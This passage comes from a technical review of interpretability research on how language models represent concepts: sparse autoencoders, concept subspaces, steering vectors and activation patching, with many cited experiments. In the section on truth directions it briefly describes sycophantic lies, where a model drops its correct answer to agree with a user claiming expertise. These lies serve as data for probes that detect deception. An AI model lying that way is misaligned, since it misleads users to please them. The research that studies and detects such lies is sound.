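$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

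The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions, which serve as estimates of the write directions, and the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ do the reading. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state, while the second penalises activity in the dictionary, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them.

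The triangle shows why this can recover superposed features. A dictionary containing only the two coordinate axes and their opposites could rebuild the law direction exactly, but it would need two entries, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37. A dictionary that contains $v_2$ needs only one entry, with strength 1, for a penalty of 1. When features are sparse, the directions the model uses tend to give the lowest penalty. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries, either for each token (TopK) or on average over a batch (BatchTopK).

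With a trained SAE, an experimenter can transplant a single feature $j$ by changing its entry from the recipient's value to the donor's, where $d_j$ is the entry's dictionary direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{recipient}} + \big(f_j^{\text{donor}} - f_j^{\text{recipient}}\big)\,d_j$$

SAE entries separate concepts better than the coordinates of the hidden state do. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, scored how differently each entry or coordinate responds to different concepts, from 0 (the same range of values for every concept) to 1 (no overlap). For 14 topic classes in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the average score rose from 0.405 for coordinates to 0.680 for an SAE with about 65,000 entries. Coordinates are a weak baseline, though, because they are arbitrary. Considerable mixing also remained in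 the SAEs. In a smaller one, about 18% of the most active entries were shared by all four parts of speech tested, compared with about 38% of the most active coordinates.

### How sparse autoencoders fail

A larger dictionary can replace one medical entry with separate entries for cardiology, oncology and so on, which is called feature splitting. Narrower entries fit their texts more closely, so splitting reduces reconstruction error without increasing the number of active entries. An experimenter can still transplant the whole group, but the number of entries in "medicine" depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

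Absorption is more damaging. Suppose the model writes a medical direction for every medical text and an additional, perpendicular cardiology direction for texts about the heart. Two accurate entries would both be active on a cardiology text, for a total penalty of 2. A single entry pointing along the sum of the two directions rebuilds the same state with a strength of 1.41, and so a penalty of only 1.41. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the cardiology entry absorbs the medical component and the general medical entry stays inactive on cardiology texts. An experimenter who transplanted only the medical entry from a cardiology case would transfer nothing.

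Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial hidden states by adding together 16,384 known features linearly, with some features arranged in hierarchies. The average feature had a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, which they estimate is the crowding that a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. None of the five SAE designs they tested performed perfectly, even though the data satisfied the assumptions behind SAEs. Accurate reconstruction also didn't show that a design had found the true features. A design with nested dictionaries matched the true features best despite reconstructing the states poorly, while one with a more flexible encoder improved its reconstructions by fitting the interference between features.

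Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They placed 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of which were among the most common. The test is severe because 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce noise of about 0.45, nearly three times the figure calculated above for a large model.

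In the same study, SAEs explained 85% of the variance in real hidden states from Gemma 2 2B. An edit through the dictionary leaves the other 15% unchanged, so if it contains part of a concept's old value, that part remains in the recipient after a transplant.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs whose dictionary directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These partly random SAEs still explained 79% of the variance, and they scored 0.73 on a test of causal editing built on the benchmark of Huang and colleagues, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. The results don't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because the partly random ones could learn too. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a real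 feature, whereas chance would give about 0.02.

If the dictionary consisted of the model's own features, repeated training runs should find the same ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They counted an entry as shared if its reading and writing vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single entry in the larger run.

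| SAE design (Gemma 2 2B) | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Dictionaries trained on 25 to 50 million tokens often reconstructed the hidden states nearly as well as those from the full run, so very different dictionaries can describe the same states about equally well. In one example, the best match for a medical-topics entry in the smallest ReLU run was an entry for mathematical expressions and code.

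Paulo and Belrose found, as Ghosh and colleagues recount, that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn substantially different features, even when trained on the same data. Gerasimov and colleagues later reported that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur from run to run. If that holds generally, a subspace is a safer unit to transplant than a single feature.

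### Concepts that need a plane

Some concepts need a subspace for a more basic reason. The circle of weekdays mentioned earlier is one example. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found it in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Numbering the days $\alpha = 0$ to 6 from Monday, each day sits at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

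A single direction captures only this circle's projection onto a line. Along Monday's own direction, Monday has a value of 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both have a value of 0.62. Tilting the direction slightly gives each day a different value, but puts the days in the order Monday, Sunday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Friday, Thursday. A single steering vector also can't move every day two days ahead, because each starting day requires a different vector.

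A concept with two coordinates can still be two separate one-dimensional features, as latitude and longitude are if they vary independently. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. On a circle, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, however the axes are rotated, so the coordinates are not independent.

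Two entries in an SAE's dictionary could span the plane of such a feature, but both would have to be active for nearly every day of the week, so the sparsity penalty favours many entries spread around the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore searched for circles by grouping dictionary entries with similar directions. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the ones for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on their measure of irreducibility. They found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they do not know whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

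Changing the position on the circle can also change the model's answer. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". In its early layers, setting the position to that of another day changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. The experiment also replaced the rest of the state with its average over all the questions, in case it held a second copy of the day. The result therefore shows that the circle is enough to carry the day, but not that changing the circle would work if the rest of the state were left as it was. Still, the circle lies in a plane, which is an ordinary linear subspace, so concepts like this could still be isolated even though they need more than one direction.

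### A broad concept made of small features

Nobody knows how many features a model uses for medicine. Suppose it uses 3,000, and their directions are nearly perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If each is active at strength 1 in 1% of medical texts, a medical text activates 30 of them on average. Superposition makes it only slightly harder to isolate any one of these features, but much harder to isolate the whole collection.

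Averaging over many texts loses the details of individual cases. Here the average contains each feature at a strength of only 0.01. Scaling the average to the length of the medical part of a real text, about $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$, raises each feature to 0.1, which is still below the noise of 0.16 calculated earlier. Scaling it until every feature reaches full strength activates all 3,000 at once, which no real text does.

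Swapping a subspace that contains all 3,000 directions would preserve the details. But this subspace takes up 73% of the dimensions, so an unrelated direction would on average have 73% of its squared length inside it. The transplant would therefore replace most of the recipient's information about everything else.

A third option is to move only the 30 or so features that are active in the donor's case. This would disturb an unrelated reading by $\sqrt{30}/64$, or about 0.09, so interference would no longer be the main obstacle. But the experimenter would need a dictionary that contains the right features and a reliable way to tell which are medical. Absorption makes the labels unreliable, and in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs missed mostly rare features. The features that matter in the tractor case, such as those for organophosphates and atropine, are probably rare.

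## How separately can concepts be read in real language models?

Geometry allows concepts to be anything from cleanly separate to completely mixed, so only measurement can show how a trained model arranges them. Naowarat and colleagues add a fourth measure, interference, to the retention, leakage and purity described earlier. Interference is a classifier's error rate on the second concept when it reads only the part of the hidden state outside the subspace, which shows how much removing the subspace would damage that concept. A subspace contains its concept if retention is high and leakage is low, and it is disentangled from the second concept if purity is high and interference is low.

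They applied the framework to BERT's vectors for short biographies, labelled with two genders and 28 professions. The table lists retention, leakage, purity and interference, in that order. All four are measured as accuracies, so a low number under "other concept, inside" means high purity. Always guessing the most common label gives an accuracy of 53.5% for gender and 30.0% for profession. Classifiers that use the whole vector reach 99.1% and 74.7%.

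| Subspace in BERT | Own concept, inside | Own concept, outside | Other concept, inside | Other concept, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a probe | 99.3% | 98.7% | 30.0% | 74.5% |
| Gender, from LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 30.0% | 73.5% |
| Profession, from a probe | 77.7% | 63.8% | 86.5% | 99.2% |
| Profession, from LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 73.4% | 84.9% |
| Profession, from class averages | 72.2% | 29.8% | 99.2% | 85.2% |
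| 28 random directions (profession as own concept) | 53.4% | 74.3% | 95.4% | 99.1% |

LEACE's gender subspace is close to an isolated component. It holds all the linearly readable information about gender, and little gender information remains outside it. Removing it lowers the profession classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point.

The profession subspaces are less pure because gender can also be read from all of them, almost perfectly from the one spanned by the average vectors of the 28 professions. This is the contamination from correlated concepts described earlier, since some professions are mostly male or mostly female. The gender subspaces look purer partly because they have only one dimension. It isn't possible to tell 28 professions apart from a single number, even if that number varies with profession, so the gender subspaces' perfect purity is weak evidence that they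 encode only gender.

The results for random directions are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that concepts occupy separate places. Together, 28 random directions predict gender with 95.4% accuracy. A random subspace of the size used for gender reaches only 60.3%, so one or two random directions carry a little information about gender and a few dozen carry most of it. Fine-tuning BERT to classify professions spread information about profession even more widely. Afterwards, 28 random directions predicted profession as accurately as the whole vector, at 84.1%.

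### Concepts with an open list of values

Naowarat and colleagues also studied HuBERT, a transformer trained on recorded speech. Using LEACE, they found a subspace that retained most of the information about speech sounds, which come from a fixed list of 39. The speaker could be identified from this subspace only 5.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% by guessing. The set of possible speakers is open-ended, and a subspace fitted to 40 speakers worked poorly for 40 others. The team then fitted subspaces of increasing size to 1,172 speakers and tested them on speakers outside that group.

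| Dimensions (of 768) | Speaker, inside | Speaker, outside | Speech sound, inside | Speech sound, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 11.0% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 23.8% | 16.1% | 87.4% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 39.5% | 86.0% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 69.8% | 82.9% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 86.1% | 63.4% |

As the subspace grows, it becomes more complete but less exclusive. No size makes it both, although removing up to 300 dimensions hardly affects speech sounds. The list of diagnoses is also open-ended, so a subspace fitted to a sample of them could face the same trade-off.

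### Drawing samples from a recovered concept

The MAXBENCH benchmark measures completeness and exclusivity through the text a model writes. Appapogu and colleagues compared ten methods of locating a concept in four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The concepts were animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Most of the methods produce an affine subspace, which is a subspace shifted away from the origin. The experimenters draw random points $s$ from it and mix each into the hidden state while the model answers an unrelated prompt:

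$$s = Lz + b, \qquad h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,s$$

The columns of $L$ are the directions of the subspace, $z$ is random, and $b$ is the average hidden state for the concept. Another language model then gives the answers two scores, each from 0 to 2. The concept score rates how clearly the answer expresses the concept, and serves as a proxy for exclusivity. The diversity score rises with the variety of animals or countries mentioned, and serves as a proxy for completeness.

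On Gemma 3 1B, the best affine subspace, built from differences between the averages of individual animals, countries and so on, scored 1.64 for concept and 1.53 for diversity. A single difference-of-means direction scored 0.63 and 1.42, and a set of SAE entries scored 0.63 and 1.18. The best subspaces also produced animals that were absent from the data used to fit them. Much of their advantage came from the offset $b$. Random points in all directions around the concept's average scored 1.12 and 1.53, better than any single direction. Random points did much worse in the other three models, so the subspace's directions also mattered in those models.

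The exclusivity score measures only whether the model writes about animals, so a subspace that also carried a formal tone or a French accent could still get a perfect score. The mixing formula also shrinks everything else in the recipient's state by the factor $1-\alpha$. The results therefore show that a few dimensions and an offset can cover a concept with many values, but not what else those dimensions contain.

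### A thousand concept vectors

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured overlap on a much larger scale. They chose 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception, and had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of every pair. Matched stories share a setting and characters but express opposite sides. They computed each concept vector as the difference of means between the two sides, in six models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

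The vectors are reproducible. Vectors for the same concept computed from separate halves of the stories had a median cosine similarity above 0.99. They also detect their concepts in new stories. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers left one of the five languages out of the fitting data, the median AUROC on that language was at least 0.997.

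Part of this success could come from vocabulary, since a classifier that used only the words of the English stories reached a median of 0.986. Replacing the 60 most distinctive words with neutral ones changed eight of the ten vectors tested only slightly, with cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 to the originals. But the remaining words could still have revealed the concept.

Related concepts have very similar vectors. In Qwen3 8B, the vector for warmth against coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with the vector for empathy against indifference and 0.850 with the one for care against harm. Its median cosine with the other 1,035 concept vectors is 0.163. Scherbakov and colleagues checked whether such similar vectors could be two estimates of the same direction. For every concept in three models, the distance to the nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the uncertainty in the concept's own direction, so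 the directions are different.

Different vectors can still give overlapping readings. Moving a hidden state one unit along the empathy vector raises the reading along the warmth vector by 0.943. By the formula given earlier, a read direction for warmth that ignored empathy alone would have to be three times as long as the warmth vector, which would triple the noise. Across all 1,036 vectors, 46 dimensions account for 90% of the total squared length, so the average vector has 10% of its squared length outside them. A read direction confined to that remainder would also be about three times as long, even before the concepts within it were separated.

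Some of the overlap probably comes from the stories, since warm characters tend to be empathetic and one side of a pair is often nicer than the other. The largest shared dimension, which accounts for 23 to 25% of the squared length, runs from good to bad, with earning trust near one end and exploitation near the other. The cosine of 0.943 could therefore reflect write directions that nearly coincide, stories in which two concepts vary together, or both. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading may come from a correlated direction.

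### What the angle between two vectors depends on

An ordinary cosine has a further weakness as a measure of overlap. A change of coordinates that leaves all of a model's predictions unchanged can still change the angle between two vectors. Park and colleagues' remedy is the causal inner product. For two concept vectors $x$ and $y$ in the space of the model's output vectors, such as the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king", it is

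$$\langle x, y\rangle_C = x^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, y$$

where $\gamma$ is the output vector of a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Changing coordinates alters the covariance matrix in a way that exactly cancels the change in $x$ and $y$. Park and colleagues designed the product so that causally separable concepts, those that can vary independently, come out perpendicular.

*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (2026) tested whether the causal inner product could carry concepts between languages and found that it did not. This is evidence against that way of measuring angles, but a different linear method might still work. The vectors from Scherbakov and colleagues' stories did identify concepts in a language left out of the fitting data, though they still depended partly on language. In the middle layers of Qwen3 8B, the Mandarin stories shifted the concept vector by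 9 to 12% of its length relative to the other four languages.

### Topics that a flat boundary can divide

Two groups of hidden states are linearly separable if a flat boundary can completely separate one group from the other. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, looked for such boundaries in 11 models. They used up to 20,000 scientific abstracts on each of six topics, including physics, biology and computer science, which gives 15 pairs to compare.

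Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model separated all 15 pairs in their last layers. Most of the other recent models separated every pair except computer science and electrical engineering. The two smallest versions of GPT-2 separated none completely, although their average accuracy was still about 97%. Separability here means no errors on the abstracts used to fit the boundary, so the boundary may still make errors on new ones. The result is not trivial, though, because randomly labelled points usually stop being separable beyond about two points per dimension, and most pairs here had eight or more per dimension in Llama 3.1 8B.

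Being able to separate topics doesn't show that each topic has its own component, as the earlier example with two concepts illustrates. Suppose the medical value $a$ is 3 for every medical text and 0 for every other text, while the reasoning value $b$ varies between 0 and 2 in both groups. Readings along the medical write direction $m$ equal $a + 0.6b$, so they run from 3 to 4.2 for medical texts and from 0 to 1.2 for the rest. A threshold of 2 classifies every text correctly, even though the reading rises with reasoning in both groups. Any direction within a range of about 118 degrees separates the groups without error, but only the one along $m^*$ is unaffected by reasoning.

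A real boundary between topics can depend on many more differences. Saglam and colleagues masked words in the abstracts, starting with the rarest. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at their 10% threshold, but the other pairs remained highly separable up to 50 or 60%. The information that separates those pairs must therefore be spread over many cues besides technical terms, such as common words and style, and a direction that combines these cues is unlikely to represent only the topic.

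Their test closest to reasoning has the same limitation. They gave chat models the same questions with and without a sentence asking for step-by-step work, and the two sets of hidden states were separable. The separation might reflect a state of reasoning or just the 15 extra tokens.

### Reading one coordinate at a time

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Signs Were Always There* that concepts can be separated at the level of single coordinates. Their method, Bag of Dims, keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the hidden state. It treats a concept as a set of coordinates that tend to have particular signs when the model processes a word belonging to that concept. In four language models, they detected nearly all of 175 concepts, from animals to code constructs, with an average AUROC above 0.99. The sign of the best single coordinate for a concept typically distinguished its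 words from other words with about 87% accuracy, with errors on both groups weighted equally.

The paper argues that one can read each coordinate on its own because coordinates share almost no information. In three vision and audio models, a pair of coordinates shared 0.001 to 0.002 bits of information, where one bit would mean that the sign of one determined the sign of the other. The paper claims the same near-independence for language models.

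Coordinates can be independent of each other even if each one mixes several concepts. Suppose the strengths of two concepts, $a$ and $b$, are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If a model stored $a+b$ in one coordinate and $a-b$ in another, the coordinates would share no information, but each would mix both concepts. Nalagatla and colleagues' own catalogue suggests such mixing. In one layer of Mistral 7B, they found 81,006 concepts (mostly small groups of related words), with a median of 92 coordinates each. If 92 is typical, each of the model's 4,096 coordinates belongs to roughly 1,800 concepts on average.

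The catalogue is also limited because Nalagatla and colleagues built it from single words without context. In running text, about 42% of the coordinates changed sign, mainly those with small values, though concepts could still be detected with an average AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96. The coordinates that best reveal a concept were almost unrelated to those that make the model produce it (rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11), an extreme case of the difference between reading and writing vectors.

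Success with signs also doesn't show that coordinates are special, because the signs of a hidden state's components along a few thousand random directions would preserve most of the angle between two hidden states too. A randomly rotated model might therefore give similar results.

### General and specific directions for truth

Researchers have disagreed about whether models represent truth along one direction or in several unrelated ways. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality. They collected true and false statements covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and added two other kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In expectation-inverted lies, the prompt asks for dishonest statements,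 so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as a lie.

In Llama 3.3 70B, linear probes trained on one of the five types worked well on the others, but were close to chance on both kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, so it tended to rank them in reverse. A probe trained on all the data together worked well everywhere.

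A general direction could therefore exist despite the poor transfer between individual datasets. A probe trained on one dataset can combine a general component with one that works only on that dataset. If the dataset-specific component is noisy or reversed in another dataset, it can hide the general one.

Ying and colleagues devised Stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection), a two-stage form of erasure, to separate the components. In the first stage, they trained a probe on all the types together, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five probes, whose directions were perpendicular to each other, were accurate on every type. In the second stage, they removed the first four of these directions and trained new probes on one type at a time. These probes remained accurate on their own type, but their accuracy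 on the others fell towards 50%.

The second stage removes what generalises, so the method itself partly causes the poor transfer afterwards. It is more informative that enough information remained to classify each type accurately. The researchers also used LEACE to erase truth for selected types and tested the surviving probes on the rest. Some probes worked on certain types but not others, which indicates that only some of the types share those directions.

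A general probe need not correspond to a single shared direction. Suppose that truth moves the hidden state along $t_1$ for empirical statements and along a perpendicular direction $t_2$ for fictional ones. The probe $t_1 + t_2$ reads both perfectly, although the model encodes truth in two unrelated ways. Training a probe on all statement types together could produce such a sum. Ying and colleagues define a truth direction by what one can read from it, so the sum counts as general by their definition. To transplant truth, one would also need to know how the model encodes it, which the joint probe doesn't show.

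Many different probes for the same concept can also perform well, as the five perpendicular directions show. In Scherbakov and colleagues' work, two vectors for the same concept, each built from only eight stories per side, had a cosine of just 0.39 to 0.47, but typically separated new stories with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93.

Ying and colleagues found that they could predict how well a probe would transfer from a modified cosine between its weights $w_A$ and those of a probe trained on the target data, $w_B$:

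$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Its success is less surprising because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. Ordinary cosines between probes can mislead because two weight vectors may differ greatly along dimensions in which the hidden states hardly vary, and still give almost the same readings.

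How much two concepts overlap also depends partly on the particular model, and fine-tuning can change it. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before the model was trained for chat and 0.62 afterwards.

### Which versions of the claim survive

These measurements contradict the strongest version of the claim, that any direction with information about one concept has information about all the others. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's vectors, a classifier could still predict profession almost as well as before, but its accuracy on gender was only five points above guessing. HuBERT's subspace for speech sounds revealed similarly little about the speaker.

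The claim that most directions mix concepts has much better support. In BERT, a few dozen random directions were enough to predict gender and much of profession. Directions that researchers construct deliberately, such as the profession subspaces and the warmth vector, also clearly mix concepts. Most coordinates probably do too, given how many concepts share each one in Mistral 7B, but that isn't evidence about whether other directions could separate those concepts.

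A weaker version of the sceptic's position could still be true. The clean separations were each between two fairly dissimilar concepts, such as gender and profession or speech sounds and speakers. "Medical reasoning" would have to be separated from medical topic, medical knowledge and general reasoning all at once, and these are closely related, more like warmth, empathy and care. None of these experiments tested whether a single direction can be used to read such a concept without also picking up the ones close to it.

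## Can one concept be changed without changing others?

An experimenter may be able to read a concept perfectly from a hidden state without being able to control it. Suppose a model stores a value $a$ in two coordinates, so that its hidden state is $h = (a, a)$, and its later layers use only the second. A probe on the first coordinate reads $a$ without error, but changing that coordinate never changes the output. Only interventions can therefore show whether an experimenter can change one concept without changing others.

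### Why a direction that predicts a concept may not control it

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared two behaviours of Gemma 2 2B, the first of which was output format. When asked for data in JSON, a machine-readable format, the model always enclosed its answer in code-block markers. The researchers subtracted the output vector of the code-block marker from that of the opening brace and added the result in layers 20 to 25 of 26. This removed the markers from every answer, and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions of the same length had this effect. The direction that removed the markers also distinguished the two formats when used to read the model's hidden states.

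The second behaviour was inventing facts about things that don't exist. A probe and a difference of means each perfectly separated questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" from questions about real places. But adding the difference of means made the model refuse less often and invent more. One SAE entry was active for 88% of the fake names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it didn't change the number of refusals.

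Galeone and colleagues summarise the gap as a cosine of 0.12 between a direction that detects fake names and one that produces refusals. This number is less informative than the failed steering. Each direction is the difference between the average output vectors of two hand-picked word lists, and the two directions share some words: "I" counts positively in both, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" has opposite signs. If the words' output vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The overlap might also explain why the cosine was almost identical before and after the model's chat training. Galeone and colleagues also found that the cosine does not predict whether steering will work.

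Format is an easy case because adding a brace's output vector shortly before the last layer raises the brace's score almost by definition. More generally, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that difference-of-means steering worked better across 24 concept families when the concept's direction lined up with the model's output vectors.

The result also depends on which layer is edited and whether the edit adds or subtracts the concept. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), probes at two layers of a Qwen model detected empathy equally well, but steering succeeded 58% of the time at one layer and 75% at the other. Another model, Dolphin, became more empathetic in 94% of attempts, but its output broke down when the experimenters steered it toward less empathy.

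### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain such failures by splitting the effect of a small edit into three factors. They measure a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it. To a first approximation, adding a vector $v$ changes that probability by

$$\Delta P \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\,Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

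The matrix $J$ converts the edit into changes in the score of every possible next token, and $r$ is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations and the correlation are computed over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability.

Capacity is how much the edit changes the output. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 dimensions of the hidden state, roughly 1% of them, and these dimensions varied with the context. A probe can put much of its weight on other dimensions. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the 128 directions with the highest capacity, the probes' accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score rose by 17% in Llama 3.1 8B and 118% in Gemma 2 9B.

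Responsiveness depends only on the concept's current probability $q$, because $\sigma_p(r) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. It is 0.5 when $q$ is 50%, about 0.1 when $q$ is 1%, and 0.01 when $q$ is 0.01%. In the experiments, when edits left the text fluent, about 94.5% of the probability they added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. A medical component transplanted into a sentence about furniture is therefore unlikely to produce the word "atropine".

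Alignment measures whether the edit raises the right tokens. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", adding a "green" direction at the final token has over three times the capacity of adding it at earlier positions, but its alignment is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The edit at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of the edit at the final token.

The best direction for a concept also differs between contexts. For each of 50 concepts, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that would most increase its probability in each of eight neutral contexts. The directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular in early layers. They were more similar in later layers, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. Two directions could still have the same effect if they differed only in ways that don't affect later layers, so the researchers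 also applied each direction in the other contexts. There, it had less than a tenth of the alignment of the best direction for that context in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

These results make it unlikely that a single medical vector is best in every context, but one could still be moderately effective. If every context's best direction has a cosine of 0.45 with one shared direction and the remainders are perpendicular to each other, any two of the best directions have a cosine of only 0.2. A fixed vector along the shared direction would still have some effect in every context. That effect could be unreliable, because adding a concept's difference of means could make the concept less likely in contexts where it was poorly aligned.

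### Changing the language or the word in a translation

Despite these obstacles, some transplants have changed one thing and preserved another. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that give five examples of translated words and then a new word to translate. In one set-up, Llama 2 7B had to translate "book" from German to Italian in the donor prompt and "lemon" from French to Chinese in the recipient prompt. The researchers copied the entire hidden state of the donor's last token into the recipient at one layer at a time, and the most likely answer depended on the layer.

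| Layer of the patch | Recipient's answer | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | The output language |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian | The language and the word's meaning |

To change the meaning and keep the language, the researchers patched a different token, the word to be translated. They replaced its hidden states with the donor's, from a chosen layer to the end of the model. When that layer was between 0 and 15, the recipient produced "book" in Chinese. The donor's own answer was the Italian "libro", so the recipient can't simply have copied it.

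In both experiments, researchers moved whole hidden states without having to find a subspace. This worked because the model handles the two kinds of information in different places. The output language reaches the last token before the meaning does. At the earlier token, the meaning can change without affecting an instruction that the model takes from the rest of the prompt. This arrangement depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues report that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order for factual questions.

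A further experiment tested whether language and meaning are separate within one hidden state. If the state is a sum of a meaning component and a language component, averaging it over several languages should preserve the meaning:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i = z_{\text{meaning}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{language } i}$$

Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one word over five pairs of languages and patched the result into the recipient. The probability of the correct Chinese word rose. This suggests that concept and language are separable, since otherwise the average should have been a confusing mixture. The researchers saw the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B.

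However, one of the five donor prompts gave the word in Chinese, so the average included the state of the answer, which may account for some of the improvement. A test with definitions avoids this problem because none of its donor prompts used English. The researchers patched the averaged states into prompts that asked for a definition in English. The model's definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those it wrote when given the English word. Both tests used mostly simple words that are easy to picture.

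### Swapping the task inside one hidden state

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small subspace holds the task. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts that each contained 12 examples of one of 34 relations, such as country to capital, and made corrupted versions whose examples followed no consistent relation.

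The researchers built the subspace at layer 30 of 32. Let the rows of $H$ be the hidden states and the rows of $Y$ the output vectors for the first tokens of the correct answers. The cross-covariance $H^\top Y / n$ shows which directions in the hidden states vary with the answers, and 73 directions captured 98% of it. They then moved only the part of the state inside this subspace from the clean run to the corrupted one, using the same projection formula as in the first section.

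| Part of the state moved | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole state | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| None, with consistent examples | 66.0% | 100% |

Changing the subspace's content could also redirect the model to another task. When Tang and colleagues replaced it with the content from a run with the same subject but a different relation, 58.8% of the answers followed the new relation. The rate was 2.3% for a random subspace of the same rank and 3.3% for one fitted to an unrelated task, compared with 2.5% without any intervention.

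The transplant may have moved the answer rather than the task. Suppose the recipient prompt asks for France's language and the donor prompt asks for its capital. The donor's hidden state this close to the end of the model probably already points towards "Paris", and the researchers had fitted the subspace to the output vectors of such answers. Inserting "Paris" would then have the same effect as inserting the relation "capital of". Neither control subspace rules this out, because neither would contain the directions for the right answers. A donor prompt asking for Japan's capital would distinguish the two explanations. The recipient would answer "Paris" if the relation had moved and "Tokyo" if the answer had.

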